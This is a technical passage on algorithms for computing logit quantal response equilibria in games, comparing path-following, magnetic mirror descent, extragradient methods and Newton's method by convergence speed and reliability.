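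The time each step takes depends mainly on how the payoffs vary with the strategies. The program needs the derivative of every action's payoff with respect to every opponent's probabilities. With two players, these derivatives are the entries of the payoff tables, so they need no extra calculation. Bland and Turocy report that their code takes around 20 minutes to trace the curve for a two-bidder auction with 50 types of bidder and 100 possible bids for each. With more players, calculating payoffs takes most of the time. Using an approximate derivative matrix can save much of that time, and the result stays accurate because the correction step still has to satisfy the exact equations.

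No known method is fast for every game. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) proves that finding the equilibrium selected by several related path-following methods is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. The proof does not cover the logit path, and the games that people study in experiments are usually far from the worst case.

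Newer path-following methods focus on games with several moves, such as poker. A player with ten decision points and two actions at each has 1,024 complete plans of play, so the ordinary payoff table soon becomes too large. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) uses sequences of moves instead of complete plans. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) points out that some variables along the logit path can go to minus infinity, and proposes a different path with an entropy term. Both methods are meant to find refinements of Nash equilibrium, so neither replaces Gambit for computing a logit equilibrium at a fixed noise level.

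### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, developed magnetic mirror descent for two-player zero-sum games. Each update raises expected payoff, with one penalty for moving far from the current strategy and another for being far from a fixed reference strategy, the "magnet". With uniform play as the magnet, the new probabilities are proportional to

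(xᵢ exp(ηuᵢ))^(1/(1 + ητ)),

where η is the learning rate. Taking logarithms, with b as the logit response, gives

new ln xᵢ = (1 − s) ln xᵢ + s ln bᵢ + constant, with s = ητ/(1 + ητ).

Magnetic mirror descent is the damped iteration applied to the logarithms of the probabilities. Near an equilibrium, averaging logarithms has the same first-order effect as averaging probabilities, so both methods have the same stability limits, with s in place of α. Magnetic mirror descent therefore can't stabilise the equilibrium of Shapley's game below τ = 1/6 either.

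For zero-sum games whose payoffs are at most L in absolute value, Sokota and colleagues prove convergence with any constant η up to τ/L². Each iteration shrinks the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium to the current strategies by a factor of at least 1 + ητ. In matching pennies, the largest allowed η gives s = τ²/(1 + τ²), the best constant step for the damped iteration, so the method is no faster there. However, its guarantee holds from any starting point that gives every action a positive probability, whereas the safe constant step for the damped iteration came from a local argument.

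The guarantee also extends to games with several moves, if the program stores strategies as sequences. Sokota and colleagues tested this on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and small versions of the board game Hex and of liar's dice. For Kuhn poker and Hex, Gambit supplied the exact equilibrium, and the distance to it fell exponentially. Leduc poker has 9,300 positions before the end of play and liar's dice has 8,176, and Gambit had difficulty with games of that size. So for these two games the researchers measured the players' total gain from best responses in the game with entropy terms, which needs no reference solution. This gain also fell exponentially.

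*Computing Logit Equilibria by Stochastic Fictitious Play* also tests a second version that applies the update separately at each decision point. This version converged in the same four games, although its convergence has not been proved. It computes a different equilibrium, in which noise enters at every decision instead of once for the whole plan. Gambit uses the same definition by default for games with several moves, so two correct solvers can return different answers for the same game.

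### Extragradient methods

At low noise, the damped iteration and magnetic mirror descent need very short steps because each player responds to where the opponent is now. Extragradient methods respond to where the opponent is about to be. Cen and colleagues' predictive update (PU) first computes provisional new strategies x̄ and ȳ. It then goes back to the old strategies and updates them against the provisional ones:

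new xᵢ ∝ xᵢ^(1 − ητ) exp(η(Aȳ)ᵢ),

and likewise for player 2. In matching pennies, the response to a displacement is at a right angle to it. Looking ahead adds a second right-angle turn, and two such turns point back towards the equilibrium. At τ = 0.1 and the largest η that the theory allows, the error near the equilibrium halves every four or five iterations, compared with about every 140 for the damped iteration.

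PU calculates expected payoffs twice per iteration. Cen and colleagues' other method, optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), calculates them only once, because it reuses the previous provisional strategies for its prediction. For both methods, the divergence from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ητ)^t in every two-player zero-sum game. With payoffs between −1 and 1, η can be as large as 1/(2 + τ) for PU. For OMWU, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives the limit as the smaller of 1/(2 + 2τ) and 1/4. Because these limits hardly depend on τ, the number of iterations needed to guarantee a given reduction grows like 1/τ as τ shrinks, instead of 1/τ². The table shows how many iterations guarantee a millionfold reduction in the divergence.

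| τ | Magnetic mirror descent | PU | OMWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,390 | 284 | 546 |
| 0.01 | 138,000 | 2,770 | 5,520 |

PU and OMWU take almost the same number of payoff calculations, and they behaved almost identically in Cen and colleagues' tests on random games with 100 actions per player. To reach a Nash gap of ε, both methods need about 1/ε iterations, ignoring logarithms, compared with the 1/ε² proved for the damped iteration. Sokota and colleagues compared both with magnetic mirror descent on four games taken from Diplomacy, the largest with 50 actions per player, and all three methods converged exponentially.

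### Newton's method

Newton's method can also start from the result of another solver. It replaces the current profile x by

x − (I − M)⁻¹(x − L(x)),

where L(x) is the profile of logit responses. Close to an equilibrium, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each iteration. In matching pennies at τ = 0.1, suppose both players choose Heads with probability 0.51. Two Newton steps reduce the error to about 0.00000001, which would take the damped iteration about 3,000 iterations.

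Newton's method needs a good starting point. If both players instead start at 0.6, the first two Newton steps move them to a region where the logit responses are almost flat. M is then nearly zero, the formula reduces to the undamped iteration, and both players switch forever between nearly certain Heads and nearly certain Tails. Newton's method can also converge to an unstable equilibrium, or step outside the range of valid probabilities unless the program works with their logarithms. Solving the linear system is also slow when there are many actions. For two players with a thousand actions each, a Newton step takes about five billion operations, while a damped iteration takes two million multiplications.

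Some programs instead pass the problem to a general-purpose optimizer. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2022), for example, minimizes the sum of squared differences between the strategies and their logit responses. Bland and Turocy advise against this approach because squaring makes a badly conditioned problem much worse. If the original equations magnify errors a thousandfold, the squared version magnifies them about a millionfold. The optimizer may also stop at a local minimum where this sum is above zero, which is not an equilibrium.

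### Which solver suits which game

| Game and aim | Solver | What the user can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum, moderate noise | damped iteration | convergence from any start if the steps shrink |
| Two-player zero-sum, low noise | PU or OMWU | fast convergence from any start |
| Two-player zero-sum with several moves | magnetic mirror descent on sequences | exponential convergence |
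| Potential or supermodular | damped iteration from several starts | usually a stable equilibrium, perhaps one of several |
| Small game outside these classes | path-following, then the eigenvalue check | an equilibrium, possibly unstable |
| Estimating λ from data | path-following | the best fit on the curve it traces |
| Many players, payoffs only by simulation | ADIDAS | good results in tests, but no proof for the full program |

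If only a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is needed, linear programming can find one without a noise level, provided the payoff table is not too large. For larger games, Markakis and Santorinaios prove that the Nash gap of their fictitious play with optimised steps falls in proportion to 1/T after T iterations, with a constant that depends on the game. Their method was faster than ordinary fictitious play in their experiments on random games, but it does not compute logit equilibria.

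When a program solves thousands of small games, as Albatross does, no one can inspect every run. The program can run the damped iteration on all the games, record each final residual, and send only the games with a large residual to a path-following solver.
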